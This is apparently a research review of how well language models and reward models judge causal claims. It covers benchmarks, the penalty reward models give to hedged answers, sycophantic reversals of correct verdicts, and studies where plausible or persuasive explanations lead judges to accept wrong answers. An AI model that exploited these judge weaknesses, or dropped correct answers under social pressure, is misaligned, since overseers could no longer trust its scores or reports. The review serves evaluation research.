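*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on data with more than 500 rows per problem. Its benchmark, CausalPitfalls, has 75 questions on six kinds of statistical trap. In one, a drug seems to help patients overall but harms both the young and the old, because age affects who takes it and who recovers. Models either read the data directly or wrote code to analyse it. GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric, and the scores below are percentages of the available points.

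| Kind of trap | o4-mini, direct | o4-mini, with code | GPT-4.1, direct | GPT-4.1, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounding and biased selection | 41 | 62 | 17 | 47 |
| Experiments and effect sizes | 45 | 52 | 34 | 43 |
| What would have happened otherwise | 19 | 17 | 7 | 12 |
| Effects that work through a third factor | 58 | 50 | 53 | 49 |
| Which variable causes which | 37 | 27 | 16 | 24 |
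| Whether a result holds elsewhere | 44 | 51 | 24 | 49 |
| Average | 41 | 43 | 25 | 37 |

These were the best two models when they could use code. Code helped most with confounding, which requires comparing similar cases across hundreds of rows, because a program does that better than a model reading a table. Using code made some weak models worse because the code they wrote often failed. Mistral-7b's average fell from 14 to 8.

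Each problem came in five versions with fewer and fewer hints. In the confounding problems, the easiest version named the confounder and told the model to adjust for it, and the hardest just asked whether the treatment affected the outcome. Without code, o4-mini's average across all the traps fell from 61 percent on the easiest versions to 18 percent on the hardest, and GPT-4.1's fell from 38 to 8. With code, o4-mini's average fell from 57 to 33 and GPT-4.1's from 58 to 20. Part of the decline may have come from models not knowing what the rubric required, since the easier versions also spelled out what to report. Still, a judge usually gets no hints, so the hardest versions are closest to its task.

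Du and colleagues also made up data on whether a drink was good for people's health and changed only its name, calling it either HealthPlus or UltraSugar. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful regardless of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the drink beneficial every time, even when the data showed harm. These models are now old, but relying on how plausible a cause sounds would be a worrying mistake in a judge.

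GPT-4o's results as the grader are more encouraging. Three doctoral students in statistics marked 150 of the same answers, and GPT-4o's marks differed from theirs by 11 percent of the available points on average. So a model that makes causal mistakes may still grade fairly well when given a rubric that specifies which mistake to look for. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because most answers scored badly, and a grader that gave every answer low marks would also have come fairly close.

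### Causes where the data show none

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, borrowed a task from psychology. Participants read about patients one at a time, learning whether each took a medicine and whether each recovered, and then rate how well the medicine works. In every case the recovery rate is the same with the medicine as without it, for instance:

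| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 40 | 60 |
| Did not take the pill | 40 | 60 |

Carro and colleagues wrote 1,000 such cases, each with 20 to 100 patients, and gave them to three models as lists. A rating of 0 means the medicine doesn't work, 50 that it is quite effective, and 100 that it is totally effective.

| Model | Average rating | Share of ratings at 0 |
|---|---|---|
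| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41 | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 21% |

A rating slightly above 0 could be reasonable, since 20 patients are too few to rule out a small effect. The models rated invented medicines at least as highly as real ones, so prior knowledge of real drugs can't be the main reason for their ratings, though it could justify a high rating for a drug such as paracetamol.

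Carro and colleagues point out that models may avoid the ends of a scale, which would push every rating above 0. They also had no comparable human results and did not ask the models to reason step by step. A model that first counted the patients in each group would probably do much better. The study is therefore good evidence about quick ratings by older models, but weaker evidence about current models that reason first. Its results still matter for judging, because an ordinary reward model gives its score without writing out any reasoning.

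### Noticing what an answer leaves out

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a study of whether models voice causal doubt when giving advice, points out that CLadder is a closed test, meaning each problem contains all the information needed to solve it. Corr2Cause is also closed, and its puzzles even rule out hidden causes. The pill task always gives the model the outcomes for the patients who didn't take the pill.

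A judge of ordinary prose often has much less information than a Corr2Cause puzzle provides. A puzzle based on the support-staff example would include rank as a variable and state that assistant use and ticket counts are unrelated within each rank. The judge might see only "people who use the assistant close 12 more tickets a day, so it makes them faster", and would have to think of rank, or some other difference between the groups, unprompted. If the answer said only that 40 of 50 users felt faster, the judge would have to notice that there was no comparison group. Even the hardest CausalPitfalls questions are easier in this respect, because a confounder that the question doesn't name can still have its own column in the data.

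In other ways, a judge's task is easier than these tests. A judge doesn't have to find the true cause, and it can use what it knows about offices or medicine, which it can't do when the variables are just letters such as A and B. A model that scores low on Corr2Cause may therefore still be a good judge, and a high score shows only that a model can follow the rules once somebody has listed the relevant facts.

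*BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) comes closer to the judge's task by testing whether models can find passages in real news that invite biased thinking. Trained annotators marked 50 articles for nine kinds of bias. One of them, illusory correlation, covers text that links two things without enough support, including correlation presented as cause. An example from the annotators' guide blames a new mayor's policies for a rise in crime the day after the mayor took office. The final labels include 39 cases of illusory correlation in 16 of the articles.

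After seeing ten annotated articles, six leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, had an average F1 of 0.18 out of 1 for locating passages that show illusory correlation. They scored two to four times as high at telling whether an article contained any.

People also find it hard to identify illusory correlation. When the two annotators marked it, the words they chose overlapped with an F1 of only 0.50. This measure is more lenient than the one used for the models, which required a close match for each passage. Fettach and De Bie report the strict measure for people only for several categories combined. On that measure, excluding repeated claims, the most common category, the annotators scored 0.44 against each other and the models scored between 0.12 and 0.16.

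The models had a one-line definition of each bias, while the annotators had a detailed guide. Fettach and De Bie also did not request any reasoning mode. Better instructions and more time to reason might narrow the gap. Only 16 articles contained illusory correlation, so the exact scores are also uncertain.

A reward model only has to lower the score of a bad answer, so detecting an error may matter more than finding the exact sentence. But the low location scores suggest that models often identify the wrong passage even when they judge the article correctly. If a reward model did the same, training could teach a language model to drop a harmless sentence and keep the unsupported causal claim.

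## Do reward models prefer confident causal claims to cautious ones?

If the manager's question includes only the average ticket counts, the best answer is that the counts don't show whether the assistant works. That sounds less decisive than "it adds 12 tickets a day", so a reward model that penalises uncertain wording could score the overclaim higher because of its wording alone. Researchers have found this penalty in several reward models, mostly by testing them on factual questions.

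### The penalty for hedging

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on four sets of questions covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They worded candidate answers in two ways, "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". If C is a right answer, I is a wrong one and U is the hedge, they argue that a scorer with some knowledge of the subject should follow this order:

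$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

A reward model should score a right answer above a wrong one, however either is worded. Needless hedging makes a right answer slightly less useful, while hedging a wrong answer at least warns the reader.

The reward models departed from this order in two ways. When they scored the same wrong answer in both wordings, they usually favoured the plain wording over the hedged one in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The exception was the Allen Institute for AI's model on a set called PlausibleQA. The models also preferred the right answer to a plainly worded wrong one less often when the right answer was hedged, by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

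Fein and colleagues then tried a simple correction. Before a reward model gives its score, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, h. They averaged these lists over hedged answers and over plain answers, took the difference between the averages, and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction p that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from each new text before the last layer computed the score:

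$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

This needs no retraining. The table gives the results before and after the correction, with ranges across the four question sets.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged (points) | Hedged wrong answer preferred to plain wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 → −3.6 | 27–39% → 44–49% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 | 2–10% → 50–83% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 → 1.8 | 3–24% → 60–70% |
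| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 → 0.5 | 6–63% → 57–80% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 → 0.8 | 1–10% → 47–76% |

The loss of accuracy almost disappeared, and the models' average score on the general benchmark RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1 percent. Ideally, the models would always rank the hedged wrong answer above the plain one, but the corrected models still fell well short of that.

The correction did make the models' preferences more sensible. Before it, on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, they preferred the plain wording of a right answer almost regardless of whether they could identify that answer. After it, they preferred the plain wording 58 to 75 percent of the time when they had ranked the right answer first, and 34 to 50 percent of the time when they had not.

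These results apply only partly to causal explanations. In them, the hedge is a stock phrase attached to an answer that is either right or wrong, and the correction does not teach the model what a set of figures can support. For the manager's question, the correction might remove an unfair penalty on the cautious answer, but the reward model would still have to recognise that the caution was justified.

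Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, had earlier found the same penalty in the DeBERTa model, using questions about capital cities. The model preferred plain openings, which averaged 4.03, to emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's", which averaged 0.82, and hedged ones, which averaged −1.86. This preference is relevant to causal overclaiming because an overclaim such as "the assistant adds 12 tickets a day" is also a plain statement.

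Zhou and colleagues also examined the preference data behind that reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02 percent of the rejected texts and 4.47 percent of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, annotators preferred hedged texts 9 percent less often than plain ones. That bias is mild, but under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of 5.89 points would mean that the plain answer wins 99.7 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because short answers about capitals differ from the texts in the training data. Still, it suggests that a reward model can turn annotators' slight preference for plain texts into a strong one.

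### When a hedge deserves a lower score

The penalty for hedging is defensible because people and models often hedge when they don't know the answer. A judge that can't check the answer may do well to treat a hedge as a warning. In IBE-Eval, the scoring system for causal explanations, hedging was one of the more useful signs of a wrong answer. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models from 2023 to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, the emphatic answers were right 53 percent of the time and the hedged ones 32 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

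These figures also give an idea of how large the penalty should be. The odds that an answer is right are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. Replacing an emphatic answer with a hedged one multiplies those odds by

$$\frac{0.32/0.68}{0.53/0.47} \approx 0.42$$

A hedge should lower a judge's confidence in an answer more when the judge knows little about the subject than when it knows the subject well. If a judge is 60 percent sure that an emphatic answer is right, it should be only 38 percent sure of the same answer with a hedge, but a judge that was 95 percent sure should still be 89 percent sure. (This assumes that the wording and the judge's own knowledge are independent pieces of evidence.) Some of the 22.6-point loss may therefore be reasonable, because it may come from questions on which the reward models could barely tell the two answers apart.

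The defence is much weaker if the judge has the correct answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested language models prompted to mark answers as correct or incorrect against a reference answer. GPT-4o accepted 92.7 percent of one set of correct answers when they were worded plainly, but only 73.7 percent when they included a hedge. For Llama 3 8B, the rate fell from 95.0 to 47.8 percent. GPT-4 Turbo showed no consistent penalty. Human markers were about equally accurate on plain answers (87.3 percent) and hedged ones (87.0 percent).

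Some of the hedges were strong, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a strict grader might treat as a refusal to answer. The penalty also depended on the task. GPT-4o's accuracy at choosing between a right and a wrong answer fell only from 93.3 to 88.3 percent when the right answer was hedged. These judges are old, and the larger ones were usually less affected by wording, so current judges may do better.

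A more basic problem with the defence is that a cautious answer to a causal question may be a correct claim about the evidence rather than an unsure guess. "I'm not sure, but I think the assistant adds 12 tickets" is an unsure guess. "These averages can't show whether the assistant helps, because the best staff may have received it first" is a definite and correct claim. A better-informed writer could answer a quiz question plainly, but nobody could work out the assistant's effect from two averages, so the fact that hedged quiz answers are often wrong is no reason to mark this answer down.

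A reward model could still confuse the two if it had learned to penalise words such as "may" and "can't show". None of these experiments tested for this.

### Caution that depends on the question

Language models can express appropriate doubt about causal claims, but whether they do depends heavily on how a question is worded. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, a working paper from June 2026, tested four leading models on six business scenarios, none of which contained enough evidence for a causal conclusion. In one, report-writing time fell by 40 percent after a firm adopted AI, but the firm had improved its workflow at the same time.

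Each scenario came in two versions with the same statistics. The academic version asked the model to examine the data from the perspective of causal relationships. The advisory version asked what management should do, in a form suitable for a management meeting. Ten runs of each version on each model produced 480 answers, which Claude Opus 4.7 scored from 0 to 3:

| Score | What the answer does |
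|---|---|
| 0 | Treats the correlation as causal |
| 1 | Adds only a vague reservation, such as "please consider carefully" |
| 2 | Names a specific alternative, such as a confounder or reverse causation |
| 3 | Also explains what causal evidence would require, such as a control group or a randomised comparison |

An answer counted as cautious if it scored at least 2, so polite hedging was not enough. In a second experiment, the models answered the advisory questions again and were then told, "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The last column shows the share of incautious answers that became cautious after this request.

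| Model | Cautious, academic | Cautious, advisory | Became cautious when asked to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 71% |

The models could clearly name the problems. But the results depend more on the exact wording than the contrast between "academic" and "advisory" suggests. Of the 35 cautious advisory answers, 34 came from one scenario, in which the user asked how to judge whether to adopt AI. The other five scenarios produced only 1 cautious answer out of 200, and in most of them the user asked for help proposing, introducing or explaining a course of action.

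The paper suggests that training models to be helpful may suppress their caution. This is plausible, since people may well prefer advice they can use at once, but the study does not show that reward training caused the drop in caution. It tested only finished models, not versions from before reward training, and it did not measure how a reward model would score the cautious and incautious answers. A simpler explanation is that the models were answering different questions, since the academic prompt asked explicitly about causal relationships and the advisory prompt asked for a recommendation.

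The request to reconsider also mentioned causal relationships, and the study had no neutral follow-up, such as "please think again", for comparison. That comparison would have been useful because models sometimes change their answers simply because someone questions them. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, Chang (2026) had models judge whether causal claims were valid and then told them they were probably wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned 75 percent of its correct verdicts, and GPT-5.2 abandoned 13 percent. Some of the added caution in the business scenarios may also have been a response to implied criticism, although that alone wouldn't explain how a model could name a specific confounder.

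The scoring gives some reason to trust model judges. The working paper's author, an econometrics expert, scored 50 of the answers without seeing Opus 4.7's marks, and the two agreed on 90 percent of them. This is a narrow check, because all 50 were Opus 4.7's own advisory answers, but it is consistent with GPT-4o's fairly accurate marking on CausalPitfalls.

An earlier study also shows how a request can encourage overclaiming. In *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2024) gave three models 100 research abstracts about spurious correlations, such as one between UFO sightings in Utah and the number of US patents. Asked for a catchy headline, GPT-4o mini presented the link as causal 35 percent of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 34 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so least often, at a rate close to the 22 percent that other researchers had found in human-written press releases.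 All three models made more causal claims when the user wrongly described the relationship as causal. Asking for a catchy headline invites exaggeration, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models would explain the same findings to someone trying to understand them.

### Spotting exaggeration without allowing for it

A judge can also recognise an overclaim when asked and still be swayed by it when giving a score. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found this in 22 language models that read abstracts of cancer trials. In each of the 30 trials, the treatment had no statistically significant benefit on the main outcome, but the published abstract made it sound beneficial. Researchers in an earlier study had rewritten every abstract to remove the exaggeration. In one conclusion, for example, they changed "at least as effective" to "not more effective".

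The models rated how likely each treatment was to benefit patients, on a scale from 0 to 10. On average, they rated treatments 3.38 points higher when the abstract was exaggerated than when it was neutral. For human experts who had rated the same abstracts, the difference was only 0.71 points, and all 22 models showed a larger difference than the experts. Some difference could be reasonable, because the rewritten abstracts sometimes reported different secondary results. But the experts saw those results too, so they can't explain why the difference was so much larger for the models.

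Yet many of the models could identify the exaggeration. When asked directly whether an abstract contained it, the models were right 67 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97 percent of the time. When rating the treatments, even the models that were right more than 80 percent of the time were more influenced by the exaggeration than the experts were.

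Yun and colleagues then tried several ways of making the models use this ability:

| What the prompt included | Extra points for the exaggerated version |
|---|---|
| Only the abstract and the question | 3.38 |
| The model's own earlier verdict on whether the abstract exaggerated | 2.59 |
| The correct verdict | 1.94 |
| An instruction to check for exaggeration first, then rate the treatment | 1.14 |
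| Human experts, for comparison | 0.71 |

Checking first worked best here, but the results were less clear on a second set of 150 abstracts from other areas of medicine, for which GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions. The correct verdict helped most there, and the models' own earlier verdicts made no difference.

An ordinary reward model scores without reasoning first, similar to the first row of the table. Its score may therefore not reflect overclaiming, even if its underlying language model can detect it. The medical test differs from the support-staff example because the cancer trials assigned patients at random, so confounding was not the main concern. The abstracts overclaimed by suggesting a benefit that the trial had not established, and a reader could often detect this from the reported statistics.

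### The missing comparison

The most direct test would compare a reward model's scores for two answers based on the same evidence, one that overclaims a cause and one that properly limits the claim. A limited search of papers since mid-2025 found no such test. Existing experiments come close, but each lacks at least one of the causal overclaim, the properly limited answer and the reward model's scores.

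*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes models that compare a press release with the abstract of the study it reports, and classify whether the press release exaggerates the finding, plays it down or matches it. The hardest pairs to classify involved direct causal claims, especially when the other text's claim was causal but indirect, and the easiest were pairs of correlational claims. A reward model would need to detect the same differences in strength to judge causal claims, but these models only classified the pairs and did not score either text for quality.

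Chang comes closer on the causal side, with short written cases in which models decide whether a causal claim is justified. In the first group, 50 claims were valid and 50 were not. All five models rejected at least 96 percent of the invalid claims, but some of them also rejected many valid ones:

| Model | Invalid claims rejected | Valid claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 0% |
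| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 96% | 60% |

A judge can also be too cautious. Claude 3.5 Haiku would be excellent at catching unsupported causal claims, but it would also wrongly flag many sound ones, so training a model against it could teach the model to doubt well-supported causes. Chang also reports excessive caution on counterfactual questions, where GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" 92 percent of the time. That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown of errors, which attributes only 15 percent of the model's answers to excessive hedging.

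A good test would therefore need cases where the confident answer deserves to win. The support-staff example could supply both kinds:

| Evidence in the prompt | Answer that should score higher |
|---|---|
| Only the averages of 36 and 24 | "Users close 12 more tickets a day, but these figures can't show why." |
| The same averages, and the company chose the users at random | "The assistant adds about 12 tickets a day." |

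A reward model that always scored confident claims higher would get only the second case right, and one that always scored cautious claims higher would get only the first right. To get both right, a model would have to use the information about how the company chose the users.

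## Does a plausible explanation make a judge accept a wrong answer?

A chatbot usually gives an explanation with a causal claim. It might tell the manager that the assistant drafts routine replies, so staff spend less time typing and close 12 more tickets a day. The explanation sounds reasonable, but it gives a judge little reason to believe the figure because it contains no information about who received the assistant. Experiments on images and factual questions suggest that many judges would still be more likely to accept the claim with the explanation than without it.

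### The same answer with different explanations

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models that take images and text as input, using them as judges. Their benchmark, JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation), contains questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini supplied one answer to each question. Each judge gets the image, question and answer, and rates the answer as definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. In the main set of 180 questions, 96 answers are wrong and 84 are right.

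Each answer stays the same while the explanation that comes with it changes:

- An ordinary explanation is a justification of 80 to 100 words, written after the answer.
- A reasoning trace is the text that GPT-5.4 mini produced together with the answer.
- A persuasive explanation is a rewritten trace that uses one of 41 techniques, such as flattery, threats or appeals to experts.
- An empty explanation refers to careful analysis and "key visual elements" but names nothing in the image.
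- A mismatched explanation is the reasoning trace for a different question of the same kind.

The table shows the average detection rate and false alarm rate of the 14 judges, counting both "incorrect" ratings as rejections.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% |
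| Empty | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% |

Ordinary explanations misled the judges as much as persuasive ones. Three models, two of which were also judges, rated how much persuasive rhetoric each of the 41 techniques added. These ratings did not correlate with how much each technique lowered the judges' rejection of wrong answers. Threats, rated the most rhetorical, lowered it by 15.2 points, while packing the text with information, rated the least rhetorical, lowered it by 14.4. A model can therefore mislead judges like these with an ordinary justification, without learning to manipulate them.

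Plausible explanations also reversed confident verdicts. When judges had rated a wrong answer as definitely incorrect with no explanation attached, they accepted the same answer 36 to 39 percent of the time when it came with a plausible explanation. Some of these reversals are probably noise, since judges also reversed 10 percent of such verdicts when the explanation was empty.

Contentless text made the judges slightly stricter here, although judges in other experiments have given credit for it. Mismatched explanations made them much stricter, even though these were fluent and used the right field's vocabulary. So the judges were responding to the explanation's content, and in particular to whether it supported the answer. They were much worse at checking whether the explanation matched the image.

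Lack of knowledge only partly explains why persuasive explanations lead judges to accept wrong answers. Cai and colleagues also tested 70 easy questions with deliberately wrong answers. The judges answered 93 percent of these questions correctly themselves. They rejected 84 percent of the wrong answers when no explanation was given and 77 percent when the explanation was persuasive, a drop about half as large as in the main set. Even GPT-5.4 mini, which answered 98.5 percent of the easy questions correctly, had a rejection rate 7.2 points lower with persuasive explanations.

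### Telling right from wrong, and being willing to accept

The explanations made judges reject fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, separates two possible reasons for this change. A judge may have become better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or more willing to accept both.

The theory assumes that each answer gives the judge an impression of how correct it is. The impressions of wrong answers form one bell curve, and those of right answers form another, centred higher on the same scale. The judge accepts an answer when its impression is above a cut-off. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative c means that the cut-off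 lies below the midpoint, so the judge is biased towards accepting answers.

Both can be calculated from the rejection rates. Let W be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and R the share of right answers that it rejects. The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then

$$d' = z(W) - z(R) \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(W) + z(R)\right]$$

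The average rates without an explanation give

$$d' = -0.19 - (-0.73) = 0.54 \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.19 - 0.73) = -0.46$$

With a reasoning trace, they give

$$d' = -0.57 - (-1.19) = 0.62 \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.57 - 1.19) = -0.88$$

Discrimination barely changes, but the cut-off moves a long way towards acceptance. Cai and colleagues calculated both measures for each judge and averaged the changes, so their figures differ slightly. On average, d′ rose by 0.09 and c fell by 0.45. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in d′ runs from −0.10 to 0.31, so there may have been no real change. The interval for the change in c, from −0.56 to −0.36, excludes zero.

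The judges were already too lenient without an explanation, accepting about two thirds of the answers when only 47 percent were right. With a reasoning trace, they accepted 79 percent. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3 percent to between 56 and 57 percent, because the extra right answers they accepted almost made up for the extra wrong ones.

If a reward model raised its score equally for every plausible explanation, the increase would cancel out under the Bradley-Terry formula when both answers had one, but not when only one did. In JUPE, judges accepted 71 percent of wrong answers that came with a reasoning trace, close to the 77 percent of right answers they accepted with no explanation.

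We can use the bell curves to roughly estimate how often a judge would prefer the right answer when comparing it with a wrong one. If neither answer has an explanation, d′ is 0.54, and the judge would prefer the right answer about 65 percent of the time. If only the wrong answer has a reasoning trace, and the trace makes it look better by as much as the observed acceptance rates imply, that falls to about 55 percent. Cai and colleagues did not run this comparison, but the estimate suggests that an explanation could cancel much of a right answer's advantage.

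### Two judges that resisted

The effect varied widely across judges. When wrong answers came with explanations, the eight open models' detection rate fell by about 20 points on average. It fell less for four of the six commercial models, while the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers. The table shows these two and three other judges.

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected, no explanation | Ordinary | Reasoning trace | Persuasive |
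|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 67.7% | 63.5% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% | 38.5% | 34.4% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 27.1% | 27.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.6% | 17.7% | 12.5% | 15.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.7% | 10.4% | 12.5% | 12.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter with any of these explanations, and equally so with an empty one, so it seems to have reacted a little to the presence of text but hardly at all to the support the text offered. GPT-5.6 Luna got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it also improved with empty explanations, so careful reading of the argument can't fully explain the improvement.

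On a second set of questions, about objects in everyday scenes, Luna's detection rate fell from 75.0 to 70.8 percent with ordinary explanations, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 92.5 to 90.8 percent. Pro's smaller drop is the better evidence that a judge can resist a plausible explanation. But being good at the questions was not enough, since Gemini 3 Flash answered more of the main questions correctly than Pro did (74 percent against 65 percent) and its detection rate still fell by 8 to 10 points.

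Cai and colleagues ran every judge at its lowest reasoning setting. This was "low" for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the other Gemini models had a "minimal" setting and the GPT models could turn reasoning off, so Pro may have had more opportunity to reason. More reasoning might therefore help current models, although results from six open judges are not encouraging. Ordinary explanations raised these judges' average rating of wrong answers by 11.5 points out of 100 when the judges reasoned step by step first, compared with 14.1 when they rated immediately. But with step-by-step reasoning, the ratings started higher and ended at 73, compared with 70 without it.

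### Warnings help only a little

Cai and colleagues tried adding one sentence to the judge's instructions. They tested five such sentences on ten judges, using persuasive explanations.

| What the judge received | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| Explanation, usual instructions | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative in accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% |
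| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

The two best results were gains of 6 and 3 percentage points, which the paper describes in relative terms as improvements of 25 and 13 percent. Neither restored the average detection rate to what it was when judges saw no explanation. The benefit also varied greatly between judges. The instruction to be conservative raised Gemma 3-12B's detection rate by 22.7 points and lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by 1 point.

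Calculated from these averages, d′ is about 0.5 in every row. The two instructions that helped therefore made the judges stricter again but not much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. That could still be useful to a developer who considers accepting a wrong answer worse than rejecting a right one, but requiring a higher score before accepting an answer could have a similar effect. These tests did not cover another kind of remedy, changing the question that the judge has to answer.

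### Long reasoning and factual questions

Judges of text face the same problem when they see the reasoning behind a model's answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten language models judge answers to factual and mathematical questions, first with only the answer and then with the reasoning as well. The judges had to say "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, without reasoning first.

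Tu and colleagues point out that reasoning can stay coherent after an early mistake, and weaker judges tended to accept such reasoning. In one example, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was asked who the girl in the video for a Green Day song was. Its reasoning placed the song on the wrong album and then identified the wrong person, supposedly a fan with a connection to the band.

The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, first without the reasoning and then with it. The shares are calculated from the published rates. The answers came from either Qwen3-8B or the much stronger DeepSeek-V3.1.

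| Judge | Wrong answers by Qwen3-8B accepted | Wrong answers by DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 23% → 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 17% → 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 18% → 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 12% → 63% |

When shown Qwen3-8B's reasoning, the weak judge became far more lenient, while two of the three strong judges became stricter. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can sometimes use the reasoning to find errors. Individual cases support this, but the overall figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the stricter judges also rejected more right answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejection rate for right answers rose from 9 to 44 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 9 to 25 percent. By the formula above, discrimination fell slightly for both, from 1.88 to 1.59 for Claude and from 1.49 to 1.40 for DeepSeek.

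The judges' accuracy still rose because 77 percent of Qwen3-8B's answers were wrong, which favors a stricter judge. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved from 63 to 76 percent, but rejecting every answer would have scored 77 percent. Claude's 84 percent beats that baseline, but Claude separated right answers from wrong ones better before it was given the reasoning than after.

Even the strong judges, which had been good at recognising DeepSeek-V3.1's mistakes from the answer alone, lost most of that ability when they also saw its reasoning. Claude's discrimination fell from 2.59 to 0.42, and GPT-4o's from 2.50 to 0.68. This is a worse failure than in JUPE, where discrimination hardly changed. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks well organised even when its answer is wrong. If so, explanations could become harder to judge as the models writing them improve, unless the judges improve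 too.

Tu and colleagues then disrupted the flow of Qwen3-8B's reasoning by inserting four true but irrelevant statements, including that the Earth takes 365 days to orbit the Sun. In the set of questions they used, 44.8 percent of the answers were right. The figures are the share of all answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Original reasoning | Irrelevant facts at the start | Irrelevant facts at the end |
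|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

The inserted statements did not change which answers were right, yet DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected nearly all of the right answers. Making the statements false usually lowered acceptance further, but GPT-4o accepted more when all the statements at the start were false (23.4 percent) than when they were true. The judges had to be sure of an answer to accept it, so odd text may simply have lowered their confidence. Even so, a judge that penalises a true but irrelevant sentence this heavily gives too much weight to how well the argument reads.

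### People and irrelevant neuroscience

People also give explanations credit for material that explains nothing. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings, such as the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation gives a reason, such as that people have trouble taking another person's point of view. A bad one restates the finding, such as by saying that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. Some versions also attributed the effect to brain circuits in the frontal lobe, which added nothing to the explanation.

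The 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students rated bad explanations higher when they contained neuroscience. The 48 experts did not, and they rated good explanations lower with neuroscience than without it. All three groups still preferred good explanations to bad ones overall.

Later work supports the effect but suggests that it is modest. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom*, collected 1,624 ratings from 430 people. Neuroscience raised the ratings given by people with little expertise, and the effect shrank as expertise increased. It did not clearly help bad explanations more than good ones. Väth and colleagues also cite an analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect among laypeople.

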